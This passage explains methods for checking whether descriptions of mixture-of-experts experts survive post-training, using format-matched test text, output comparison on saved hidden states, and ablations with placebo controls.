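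Descriptions of experts should be tested on text that includes the formats in which people use the released model. Zhou and colleagues compared the neurons that mattered most for multiple-choice questions with those that mattered most for written answers in the same subject or language. On average, the two formats shared only 35% of these neurons, while separate samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A description tested only on plain documents could therefore fail on quizzes or chats even if post-training had not changed the expert.

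**Output comparison on fixed inputs** tests the computation claim. It requires saving the hidden states that reached the expert in the base model, then feeding them to both versions of the expert and measuring the relative change:

$$\text{change}=\frac{\lVert E'_e(h)-E_e(h)\rVert}{\lVert E_e(h)\rVert}$$

E′ is the expert after training. If an output doubles in length without changing direction, the relative change is 100%, while the cosine similarity stays at 1.

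A second run should use the hidden states from the released model. If the expert gives the same outputs on the old hidden states but different outputs on the new ones, the expert has not changed and the difference comes from earlier layers. Listing the tokens that each version promotes most, as Herbst and colleagues did, would show whether a numerical change affects the label. The LaTeX expert's label may still hold after a moderate change if closing brackets stay at the top of the list.

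**Repeated ablation** tests the effect claim by removing the same expert from both models, on the same text, and checking whether Δ_e is similar. Setting the expert's output to zero measures what it was contributing. Excluding it before top-k selection means the next-ranked expert is used instead, so this measures what the model cannot replace. Since experts near the cutoff can be partly interchangeable, a small effect from excluding an expert does not mean that it contributed nothing.

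Each ablation also needs controls. Removing other experts from the same layer with similar loads and routing weights shows how much damage any removal does, like the placebo masks in the OLMoE experiment. Testing on text outside the label's subject shows whether the damage is specific to that subject. If removing the LaTeX expert harms ordinary prose just as much, the label leaves out something important. Because several experts can support one behaviour, small groups are also worth removing, as well as single experts.

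There is no agreed threshold for any of these measures. It would be reasonable to require that the change from base model to released model be close to the noise floor and far below the difference between two unrelated experts. Each claim should also be judged separately. Suppose the LaTeX expert still receives the same tokens and produces the same outputs, but removing it no longer affects bracket prediction. Then the claim that it receives LaTeX tokens and promotes closing brackets can carry over to the released model, but not the claim that the model needs this expert to close brackets.
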